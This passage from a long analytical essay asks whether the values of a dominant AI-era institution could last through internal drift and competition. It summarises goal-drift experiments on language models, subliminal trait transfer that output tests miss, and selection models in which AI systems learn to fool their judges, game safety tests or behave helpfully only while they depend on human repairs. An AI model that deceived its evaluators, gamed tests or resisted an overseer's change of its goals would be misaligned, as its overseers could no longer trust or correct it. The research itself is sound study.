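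But the briefing would get longer as the world changed. A judge stored in 2060 and restarted in the year 12,000 might need years of education before it could follow a dispute over copied voters, and the education might change its values. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik doubts that a human mind could form sensible opinions about a galaxy-wide network of computers that know vastly more than any person. A central judge would also be a single point of failure, and distant colonies would wait years for its rulings.

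Frequent resets would protect the original values of systems that do routine work. The institution would test a system thoroughly, let it work for a while, and restore it to the tested state before it had time to change. A system that checked tax returns would lose little this way, but an AI scientist would lose the months of knowledge that made it useful. Systems doing that kind of work would have to run for longer, supervised by copies that had spent less time on the subject. The supervisors could block anything obviously dangerous, but they would slow research down and sometimes reject good ideas because they couldn't follow them.

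Resetting AI systems might also be a moral catastrophe, because if they have interests of their own, wiping their memories every week could do harm on a huge scale. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but point out that it wouldn't stop an unscrupulous founder.

The institution could check whether a briefing has distorted a ruling by briefing many copies of the judge in different ways, such as giving them the same arguments in different orders. If the ruling depends on which argument a copy heard first, something other than the founders' values is deciding the case. The institution could also describe the ruling accurately to a copy that hasn't heard the arguments, and ask whether the ruling breaks a rule that should never be broken.

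Running so many judges would take a lot of computation for every important decision. The comparison would also miss an argument that sways all the copies the same way, wherever it comes in the order. People often reject a conclusion at first but accept it once they know the reasons, so giving less informed copies a veto would also block some genuine learning.

If a question kept dividing the judges, the institution could refuse to consider it, settle for a safe but second-rate decision, and use weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from everyone else. A more cautious institution could ban philosophy altogether, but it would then never find out if its founders' values were mistaken or contradictory. New inventions also raise dilemmas, such as what to do about copied voters, so the most cautious institution would stop developing new technology too, leaving it very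 little to learn and almost nothing that could change its values.

Some founders would find this sacrifice much easier to accept than others. A founder who wants everyone to perform a certain ritual each morning loses little if science stops, but one who wants people to be as happy as possible needs the institution to keep learning what makes them happy, and whether animals and machines can be happy too. The most reliable safeguards therefore suit simple, dogmatic values better than open-ended ones.

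Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. That seems reasonable for an institution willing to stop learning, but less certain for one that keeps learning. They concede that they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### Whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind

Most of these safeguards would be unnecessary if an AI system kept its values in one place, separate from its knowledge and skills. The institution could then protect that part with error correction and let the rest of the system learn freely.

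In 2008, Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect AI systems to protect their goals. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy what the original cared about, so the original has a strong reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

Tomasik accepts that advanced agents would have this motive but thinks they would find it hard to act on. People have it too, which is why they make marriage vows and write company bylaws, yet human values have changed greatly. Digital minds would have the advantage of being able to copy themselves exactly. But an advanced AI system might be more like a society than a single agent, with many parts pursuing different ends. Its "values" would then be the combined result of everything the parts did, with no single file to protect. Software is also much easier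 to edit than a brain, so without deliberate protection an AI's values could change faster than human values ever have.

Self-improvement adds to the difficulty. In a remark that Tomasik quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct is bound to go wrong, because each change has its own chance of failure. If that chance were one in a million, we would expect a thousand failures. For even odds of no failures, it would have to be about 1 in 1.4 billion.

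Nobody knows how to prove such things about large neural networks, and Tomasik suspects that the more a system can learn, the less anyone can prove about it. But the calculation assumes that nobody notices a failure and reverses it. An institution with backups could survive many bad changes if it caught them in time.

Hanson doubts that AI systems will have values that can be separated from the rest of the system. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he says there are many good reasons to reject "value modularity". Tomasik quotes Hanson's earlier explanation that in larger and more complex systems, many parts influence what the system does, which makes it harder to find a small part that encodes its values. But in 2018 Hanson accepted that developers might be able to build competitive AI systems whose values were stored in small, redundant modules, insulated from changes elsewhere. He thought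 the values of such systems might drift much less from internal causes, although competition between the systems would still change which values prevailed.

This concession matters for a dominant institution, which would have no competitors to keep up with and so could insist on a modular design even if that made its AI systems slower or more expensive. Hanson's doubts therefore apply more strongly to AI that companies build for profit.

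Keeping a system's values in a module separate from its beliefs would prevent some kinds of drift, but not an ontological crisis, because the rest of the system would still have to interpret the module's contents. Even a perfect module could contain the rule "one person, one vote" forever while the system's idea of a person changed completely.

### Goal drift over long tasks

Experiments on language models can show how AI systems lose a goal under today's methods and which precautions help, but not how a system built to keep its values would behave over a million years. Developers haven't tried to build models that keep fixed values no matter what, so drift in current models doesn't prove that drift is unavoidable.

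Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models each manage a simulated investment fund. An opening instruction gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to switch. The researchers scored how far the model's investments departed from those it made without pressure, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift), and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

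All four models drifted when the instruction only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. Telling the models to pursue the goal and ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models had to seek profits as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought across 240 runs, some with 64 such steps, though in the hardest condition it was slightly too slow to sell what it already held. However, 240 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run (at 95% confidence). To have a 50% chance of no failure in a million runs, an institution would need a rate nearly 20,000 times lower than that.

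The models seem to have drifted because they imitated their own past behaviour, not because they forgot the instruction. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the models' past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

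Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the profit goal to several later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, several carried on in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, where the models decided the order in which an emergency room saw its patients, almost all of them returned to the original goal.

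These results support resets, because a model with a clean record kept its goal better than one that inherited a bad record. But an institution can't throw away all its records. If each new judge reads the earlier rulings, any drift in those rulings can pass to the new judge, even if the judge is a fresh copy of the stored model.

Models can also hold to a goal too firmly. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the opening instruction partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. This would be a serious fault in an institution whose founders wanted to let later generations change its aims.

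Some kinds of pressure are more effective than others at making AI agents depart from their instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents whose instructions conflicted with values such as privacy and security. The agents broke their instructions more often over time when the pressure appealed to one of these values, although one model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy. Arike and colleagues likewise found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show.

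Some of what these tests count as drift may therefore be a model reverting to values from its training. If so, founders would do better to train their values into the model than to write them into its instructions.

### How training changes values

Training can change a model's values without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

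Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations, and it often came early. In one small Llama model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the training. The examples were real chatbot conversations, which developers use to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. An institution that retrained its AI systems to write better reports might also change their politics without noticing.

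The next stage, in which models learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers, usually changed values much less, with exceptions that included a rise of 27 percentage points in support on climate change. The paired answers in standard datasets differ mainly in style, so they teach a model little about values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite sides of an issue, some training methods shifted the models' values considerably.

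Retraining doesn't always undo an earlier change. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of a Llama model on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of Democrats instead of Republicans. On the issues the training covered, the models generally became more one-sided than the data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias. Training on pairs of good and bad answers mostly left the bias in place when the data was balanced, and removed an extreme bias only when a clear majority of the examples opposed it.

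An earlier bias can also survive later training that reverses it. Some models leaned Republican after their first round of training and Democratic after their second. When Liu and colleagues scaled back the effect of the second round, these models switched an average of 59% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones. This is unsurprising, but it means that retraining had hidden the old values without erasing them. Someone who captured an institution and retrained its AI systems might not fully remove the founders' values.

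Developers also revise their models' values on purpose. OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in February 2025 and has updated it several times since. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution for Claude, previously a list of principles, with a longer document that explains the reasoning behind them, and said it expected to make further changes. Deliberate changes like these are not value drift, but they mean there is no long record of developers trying to hold successive models to one fixed set of values.

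### Traits passed from one model to the next

Copying a model's file preserves the model exactly, but an institution that wanted better AI would have to build new models and give them its values. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one, and several experiments have measured how well the older model's traits carry over to the new one.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or a low opinion of human nature, then trained each later generation on text from the previous one. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of the 270 trials that used documents as training text, and in those trials the models also became less coherent.

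Traits grew reliably stronger only when each generation continued from the previous model and learned to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. When every generation started from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared. An institution could therefore limit runaway changes by building each new system from the same trusted starting point.

Founders would also have a problem if their values gradually faded. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. The researchers trained a model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone, had that copy write more numbers, and repeated the process. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a trait passes from model to model in this way.

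The first model mentioned owls every time the researchers asked it to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation. At that pace it would drop below 1% by the fortieth generation. (The researchers chose two of their three starting models because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.)

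A model could also have the trait without showing it in its output. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's usual opening instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as in the owl-loving models. An institution that tested only what its AI systems said could miss such a change.

Subliminal learning is probably too fragile to pass on values reliably. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers, but not when the whole model was retrained. The effect also depended heavily on the opening instruction. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when there was no instruction.

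Liu and colleagues found that bias can pass between models by a more ordinary route, through answers to maths problems, exam questions and common-sense puzzles. When they trained small models on a politically biased model's answers, the small models picked up some of the bias in every combination they tried, even when a different developer had built them. Traits may not be copied exactly, though. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher model's trait can also strengthen related traits in its student.

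These experiments used small models and simple traits, and the researchers did not try to correct errors between generations. An institution could compare each new model with the stored original and retrain it until their answers matched. But the comparison would cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, and a more capable successor would have to handle questions beyond the original's abilities.

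### Whether the rulers would keep their own values

If an institution takes its orders from people, its values can change whenever theirs do. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several things that change human values, including hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. A ruler with advanced medicine and loyal machines could escape most of these, but one who lived for thousands of years would meet many new arguments, which could still change their values.

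Some rulers would want to change their minds and might spend centuries thinking before they settled on their aims. Even though these changes would be deliberate, they would make it hard to predict the future from the views a ruler held when they first took control.

Rulers would probably do this thinking with AI advisers. A ruler can't read everything, so the adviser would choose which arguments to present and in what order. An adviser that aimed to please might keep strengthening the ruler's existing beliefs, while another might point out when a new policy broke an old promise. A ruler's choice of adviser could therefore shape their later values as much as their original convictions did.

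Rulers might also alter their own minds. A ruler who had become a computer emulation could edit out doubt, and Omohundro's argument gives them a reason to. Edits made for other reasons, such as to think faster or feel less grief, might also change their values by accident. Suppose each edit has a 0.1% chance of changing the ruler's answer to any given moral question. No single edit would seem important, but after 1,000 edits only about 37% of the answers would never have changed (0.999^1000). The ruler approving the latest edit would no longer be much like the one who approved the first.

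*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a simple experiment of this kind, in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Across 54 runs, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. Other values appeared only in certain models, and Gemini kept changing its persona instead of settling on a stable set of values. The experiment is weak evidence about what a mind would do if it could edit itself more deeply, because the models edited only their instructions and their developers had probably trained them to value honesty and clarity.

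A ruler could guard against gradual change by storing a copy of their original mind and giving it a veto over every edit. But once they came to disagree with their younger self, they would want to overrule or delete the copy. The veto would work only if the institution's AI systems refused to let them. A ruler who wanted their present values to last would therefore have to give up some power at the start by building an institution that would disobey them if their values changed.

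## How competition changes which values survive

An institution could keep its founders' values perfectly and still lose its say over the future if others with different values grew faster. Even if nobody defeated it, its share of the world's resources would shrink a little each year until it had little influence.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. The definition excludes both competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied.

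Farming is Assadi's main historical example. The same land fed more farmers than foragers, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change if anyone had been able to choose for the whole species. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody made the decision.

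Competition can also change what the survivors want. In that case, stopping it later wouldn't undo its effects, because a world government founded in, say, the year 3000 would carry out the wishes of whoever was left by then.

Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they survive the economic cost. Assadi suggests two reasons why countries might not always survive such choices. People today live far above subsistence, which may not last if populations keep growing after economic growth reaches its limits. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. An institution that halted technological progress to protect its values from drift would give selection that time, and could therefore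 weaken its own position if it still had rivals.

### Settling space

Selection could be especially harsh in space, where nobody owns anything yet. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards stars farther out. If nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, the settlers at the frontier will eventually be those whose strategy moves them outward fastest on average. Hanson uses this effect to predict how long frontier settlers stay at each star, how many seeds they launch and how fast the seeds fly, without assuming much about what their ancestors wanted.

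A small difference in speed would be enough for one group of settlers to claim every star before a slower group arrived. Suppose one group advances at half the speed of light and another is 1% slower. By the time the faster group has travelled 1,000 light years, the slower one is 10 light years behind, or roughly twice the distance between neighbouring stars in our part of the galaxy.

Bostrom (2004) worries in *The future of human evolution* that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Assadi cites an extreme case, also from Bostrom, in which digital minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete, much as whales lost their feet. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which forms of life succeed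 in reproducing.

Hanson's result needs many generations of settlers, because each round of colonising gives slower settlers another chance to fall behind. *Space races*, a response to Hanson, points out that the model has many generations because the distances between settlements are short. If settlers could instead launch directly at very distant targets, there would be few generations, and competition within the civilisation would influence its members' behaviour much less.

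Hanson (2008) adds that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict what animals do from selection alone because animals coordinate only locally. A civilisation that agreed on rules before it spread into space might be much harder to predict from selection, and its founders' choices might matter much more.

### The arithmetic of selection

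How quickly competition would wear away a winner's values depends on how much those values cost. The standard tool for working this out is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price first published in 1970. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z).

Here z is any measurable trait, f is how many successors an actor leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance is positive if actors with more of the trait leave more successors. In the last term, z′ is the average trait among an actor's successors, and E is an average that gives more weight to actors with more successors. So a trait's average changes by the amount that selection favours it, plus the average difference between successors and the actors they came from.

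To apply this to values, let z be 1 for actors who hold the founders' values and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of z is the share who hold them. Suppose that share starts at 99%, and that holding these values costs 1% of growth per generation. Suppose also that successors always copy their predecessors' values exactly, which makes the last term zero. The odds in favour of the founders' values start at 99 to 1 and shrink by a factor of 0.99 each generation. Their share falls to half when

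99 × 0.99^n = 1,

which gives n = ln 99 / (−ln 0.99), or about 457 generations.

For humans, 457 generations would take more than 11,000 years. If developers replaced their AI systems every three months, the same decline would take 114 years.

| Cost of the values, per generation | Generations until a 99% share falls to half | Years, at four generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 11 |
| 1% | 457 | 114 |
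| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 1,150 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | about 11,500 |
| Zero | never | never |

The decline would be hard to notice at first. With a 1% disadvantage, the share of actors who hold the founders' values drops by only 0.01 percentage points in the first generation and is still 93% after 50 years. It falls fastest when it is near 50%, and after 200 years it is only about 3%.

A bigger initial victory helps surprisingly little. If the founders' side started with all but a millionth of the world, its share would take about 344 years to fall to half instead of 114. Even that side could keep at least half of the world for a million years only if its competitive disadvantage were below about one part in 290,000 per generation. A dominant institution avoids this decline only if it has no rivals or can stop them from growing.

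The last term of the equation shows another way the founders' values could survive competition. Converting 1% of their rivals' successors each generation, by persuading people or retraining AI systems, would be enough to cancel a 1% competitive disadvantage. But the term also includes any drift in how the founders' own successors interpret their values, which can work against the founders.

A winner whose values put it at even a small permanent disadvantage against competitors would eventually lose its hold on the future, while one with no disadvantage would keep it. Much of the disagreement about competition is over whether that disadvantage would be zero.

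### Whether any values can copy the winning strategy

There is a good argument that first control could give a lasting say over values, even under competition. Competition acts on what agents do, and agents with different ultimate aims can do the same things. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and another only wants to expand. If the first uses its resources on happiness straight away, it falls behind. But a patient civilisation can foresee this, expand just as fast as its rival, and use its resources on happiness once there is nothing left to claim. It might be able to start sooner if launching new colonies takes only a small fraction of a star's energy.

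People might do something similar with AI on Earth, leaving AI systems to earn money and protect them from attack while they took their time deciding what they wanted. Their own work would add so little to what the AI systems did that stopping to think would put them at almost no disadvantage. People's values would then no longer affect how well they competed, and those who began with the most resources would keep roughly their share.

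This assumes that an agent can make sure its successors share its values without slowing its growth. An agent that wants only its own values to win has to check every new AI system it builds and every colony it founds, while one that accepts any successor can skip the checks and try riskier designs. If checking reduces growth by 1% per generation, the careful agent's share declines as in the table, even though its strategy is otherwise identical.

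History gives this reply some support. Many colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, but some became very influential and kept much of the founding country's language and customs. The societies that control their members' beliefs most tightly are also not the most powerful ones today. But selection wouldn't favour complete indifference, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it passes nothing on. It would probably favour an intermediate amount of control, so the winner's values would last in part.

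Some values are also incompatible with the winning strategy. A government that cares about honesty can't deceive its rivals whenever that would help it win, and one that wants people to make the important decisions has to wait for them to decide. Handing the competition to AI wouldn't fully protect people's thinking from competitive pressure, because rivals could aim persuasive AI at the people who were supposed to be deliberating.

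This disadvantage matters only while the competition lasts, though. A 1% disadvantage in each generation would reduce a 99% share to about 97% after 100 generations, which most winners would accept. So the argument for separating values from competition seems strong for a short race, or if checking successors reliably comes to take very few resources. It is much weaker for a contest with no end, where a patient agent might forever postpone what it cares about.

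### AI systems that design their successors

Several papers from 2026 examine what selection among AI systems would favour. They identify the assumptions the answer depends on, but none of them shows what will happen.

Harris considers AI systems that design their own successors. In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, whereas an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore pictures all possible programs as a branching tree, in which each program proposes successors with certain probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its line.

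Without further assumptions, fitness doesn't have to rise. If each program can design only one successor and each is slightly worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on the programs its descendants build, so even a very capable program will eventually disappear if it designs poor successors.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value any reachable program can attain if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself that only ever makes more copies. Locked copies then take over the population.

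Suppose, for example, that η is 10% and the best reachable fitness is 2, so a program at the limit doubles each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked lines, so as a group they can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation from their own reproduction. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 loses no successors this way and grows by a factor of 1.95, so it outgrows the unlocked programs as well as any locked lines with lower fitness. The same reasoning works for any fitness just short of 2.

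Locked copies never change, but locking preserves the fittest programs, whether or not they hold the founder's values. A locked copy with the founder's values and a fitness of 1.9 still loses to one with other values and a fitness of 1.95. The founder's values are safe only if they don't reduce fitness, as in the last row of the table. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which of several equally fit programs ends up most common.

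Harris also finds that, under the same two conditions, selection maximises both a program's usefulness and its ability to fool the people who judge it. This result assumes that a program gains resources from both traits, that the gains add up, and that the traits evolve independently. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people but not the reward for gaming the tests.

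The assumption of independence matters because the best total might include little or no deception if learning to deceive made programs less capable, or if people punished deception severely enough when they found it. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any response to their rivals' behavior.

### Selection for AI that helps people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that selection could favour AI that benefits people, even when helping them has drawbacks for the AI, if the AI depends on people for repairs.

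In one model, a family of AI systems shares the same weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of its members at once. Each system either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or uses everything to multiply. A shared failure occurs with probability p in each generation. People then repair a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they can tell the two apart. Helping works as insurance because it slows a system's growth when nothing fails but makes repair more likely after a failure.

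Selection favours the mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour with the highest long-run growth. When repairs are the only thing people offer, the helpful share is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1),

where a is the AI systems' ability to repair themselves, h is people's ability to repair them, and a result below 0 or above 1 counts as 0 or 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reflects repairs that go to selfish systems by mistake, and the third reflects the systems' ability to manage without people.

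Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of resources. Even if people never make a mistake and AI can't repair itself at all, only 20% of behaviour will be helpful. The helpful share falls to zero if either of two thresholds is crossed:

- People identify helpful systems correctly less than about 86% of the time.
- The AI systems' own repair capacity reaches about 20% of what people can provide, however accurate people are.

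These results depend on people withholding repairs from selfish systems. In practice, a company would probably restore a profitable product after a crash whether or not the product was good for humanity. If people repair everything equally, selfish and helpful systems both benefit from a healthy society, and selection does not favour any helpfulness.

Rewards in normal times work much better than repairs. If helpful systems receive enough extra resources to replace what they use in helping, selection favours complete helpfulness. If helping takes 10% of a system's normal output and people judge helpfulness correctly 95% of the time, a reward of about 11% of that output would be enough. This is a concrete version of Bostrom's proposal to change what makes future forms of life succeed.

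Lo and Zhao show how such arrangements could break down. AI systems might invest in repairing themselves, and once self-repair protects them with fewer resources than helping people does, selection abruptly switches to favoring it. If the amount of human repair work is fixed, a growing AI population could also leave less of it for each system. And checking which systems are helpful takes effort, while people who don't check may benefit anyway.

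Direct control has limits too, because people who penalise systems they judge selfish will sometimes penalise helpful ones by mistake. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge 10% of systems, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and pretending to help reduces it by 15%. A penalty of less than about 12% of a system's growth is too small to make helping worthwhile. Above about 56%, mistaken penalties slow helpful systems so much that systems pretending to help grow faster.

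Lo and Zhao consider the case most relevant to a first controller, in which control ends and people neither restrict which systems can multiply nor favour helpful ones in any way. If helpful systems multiply 5% less than selfish ones in each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in a human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. Helpful systems that started with a 99% share would have 88% after one human generation and 37% after two.

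Erosion can be much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems to some extent. In three simulated cases, the helpful share had a long-run level between 20% and 48%, but it still averaged at least 87% one human generation after control ended. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years, to settle near its long-run level. A government could easily mistake such a slow decline for stability.

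Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the failure rate or the cost of helping. They also assume that members of an AI family act independently and don't plan around the selection they face. A more capable AI system might notice that being helpful gets it repaired, and behave well only as long as it needs repairs.

### When competition rewards the wrong thing

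Values can lose out even if nobody is selecting against them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that answered multiplication and subtraction problems and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers took the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors, rewrote them, and gave them to a new agent that replaced the bankrupt one.

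In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (piece of text) they wrote, and accuracy fell to 10%. Agents there that wrote out their working were right more often but went bankrupt sooner, and the surviving instructions included lines like "You are a silent calculator".

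No agent knew the rules of its market or received any feedback, so none of them could have been planning to cheat. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy had no direct effect on success in the second market, but it covaried with a trait that did. A founder who checks only whether a value is a direct disadvantage could miss this. For example, kindness might not be a disadvantage in itself, but still disappear because kind AI systems tend to write longer replies and competition favors shorter ones.

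In another version, which removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting itself may have favoured careful instructions. If so, the market that charged for text overcame that tendency, and did so quickly. In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

The collapse in accuracy depends on the experiment's design, in which the market paid for wrong answers and accuracy required more text. Real customers often notice bad work and stop paying for it. The experiment also changed only the agents' instructions, so it doesn't show how quickly competition would change values that developers had trained into a model. Pilgrim and colleagues note that they tested only one model on one kind of task.

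In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) examined a similar problem with a purely mathematical simulation. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had one score for how good it looked on a safety test and another for how much good it really did. Models that scored well on the test left more successors. A belief's real value affected reproduction only through its correlation with the test score.

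When the two scores were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs, which looked good but did harm, rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35%. When the scores matched perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs. Favouring high scorers more strongly mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on the final result.

Random changes to beliefs, which stood in for further training, raised the average test score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did no more good in reality. Eicher then tried improving the tests over time. Making the evaluators better at recognising real value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. On its own, aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs made the models slightly worse. Combining both measures with random changes reduced the deceptive share by nearly nine percentage points and increased the models' real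 value, without lowering their scores.

These results largely follow from how the simulation defines success, since a harmful belief can spread only if it does well on the test. A belief harmful enough to cause a disaster would presumably reduce a real model's chances of being copied, and Eicher lists this effect among the things to add to the simulation. The simulation is still a useful warning to a founder who plans to choose each generation of AI by testing, because selecting more strictly with a poor test won't make up for the test's flaws.

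### How early choices can survive competition

Even permanent competition can lead to different outcomes. Human bodies still share a basic plan with fish, despite hundreds of millions of years of fierce selection. Much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms, so what works best depends on what the others are already doing, and several arrangements can each be stable once they are common.

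Lo and Zhao find this pattern in their model of people who check whether AI systems are helpful. Checking is worthwhile only if enough people do it to make the AI systems behave well, and if those who check get some of the benefit that others miss. Below a critical share, people who check gain too little and their numbers dwindle to nothing. Above it, checking can spread to everyone. (If everybody shares the benefits equally, checking dies out however many people do it at first.)

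Luck can also decide the outcome. In another version of the model, a larger human population can repair more AI systems, which makes helping people more worthwhile for AI and lets the human population grow further. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point and varied only the timing of the shared failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI and giving human repair capacity time to catch up.

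A first controller could influence which way such a process goes, for instance by paying for enough inspectors to pass the critical share before it gives up control. It could not fix exactly what its successors valued. But if the model is roughly right, temporary control could still change the long-run outcome, because competition would keep the new arrangement in place.

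## Whether values can last when several powers share the world

A lasting say over the future doesn't require a single ruler, because competition erodes a founder's values only while rivals can gain by competing. If several powers shared the world and none could gain by outgrowing or attacking the others, each could keep its own values for as long as that remained true.

Assadi describes three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. Separate states could agree to avoid such practices and stick to the agreement. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and still keep its territory.

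A world government could come about through agreement as well as conquest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it believes are building nuclear weapons. It can't use force against them, however. Assadi thinks global bodies able to enforce their decisions would amount to a world government.

### How likely competition is to decide the future

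Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future, which competition brings about and almost nobody would have chosen:

The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination if there is no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage if there is neither a world government nor strong coordination.

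If each of these chances is 50%, the bound is 12.5%. It is 51% at 80% each and 0.8% at 20% each. These figures are only illustrations, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He says nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future unless they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. That is open to doubt, because patient powers with different values might compete equally well, and some early choices can survive competition. If an evolutionary future were only 60% likely in that case, the bound would drop from 12.5% to 7.5%. Assadi adds that the estimate should be lower if humanity might go extinct or lose control to AI first. A 20% chance of that would reduce the original 12.5% to 10%.

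But the true chance could be well above the bound, because a condition might hold only for a while. A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time Earth can still support complex life.

Multiplying three separate guesses is also an easy way to misuse the formula. If nobody has conquered the world, that is some evidence that conquest is hard, which makes a defensive advantage more likely. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of no defensive advantage might lower it to 30% on learning that no world government had formed, which would make the bound 7.5%.

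### Territory that is easier to hold than to take

Defence-dominance is a state of technology in which holding territory is much cheaper than taking it. A simple model shows why it would preserve an early division of the world. Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to win. A power with a share s of the world's resources can then hold out against everyone else combined if

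1 − s < k × s,

which means that s has to be more than 1/(1 + k).

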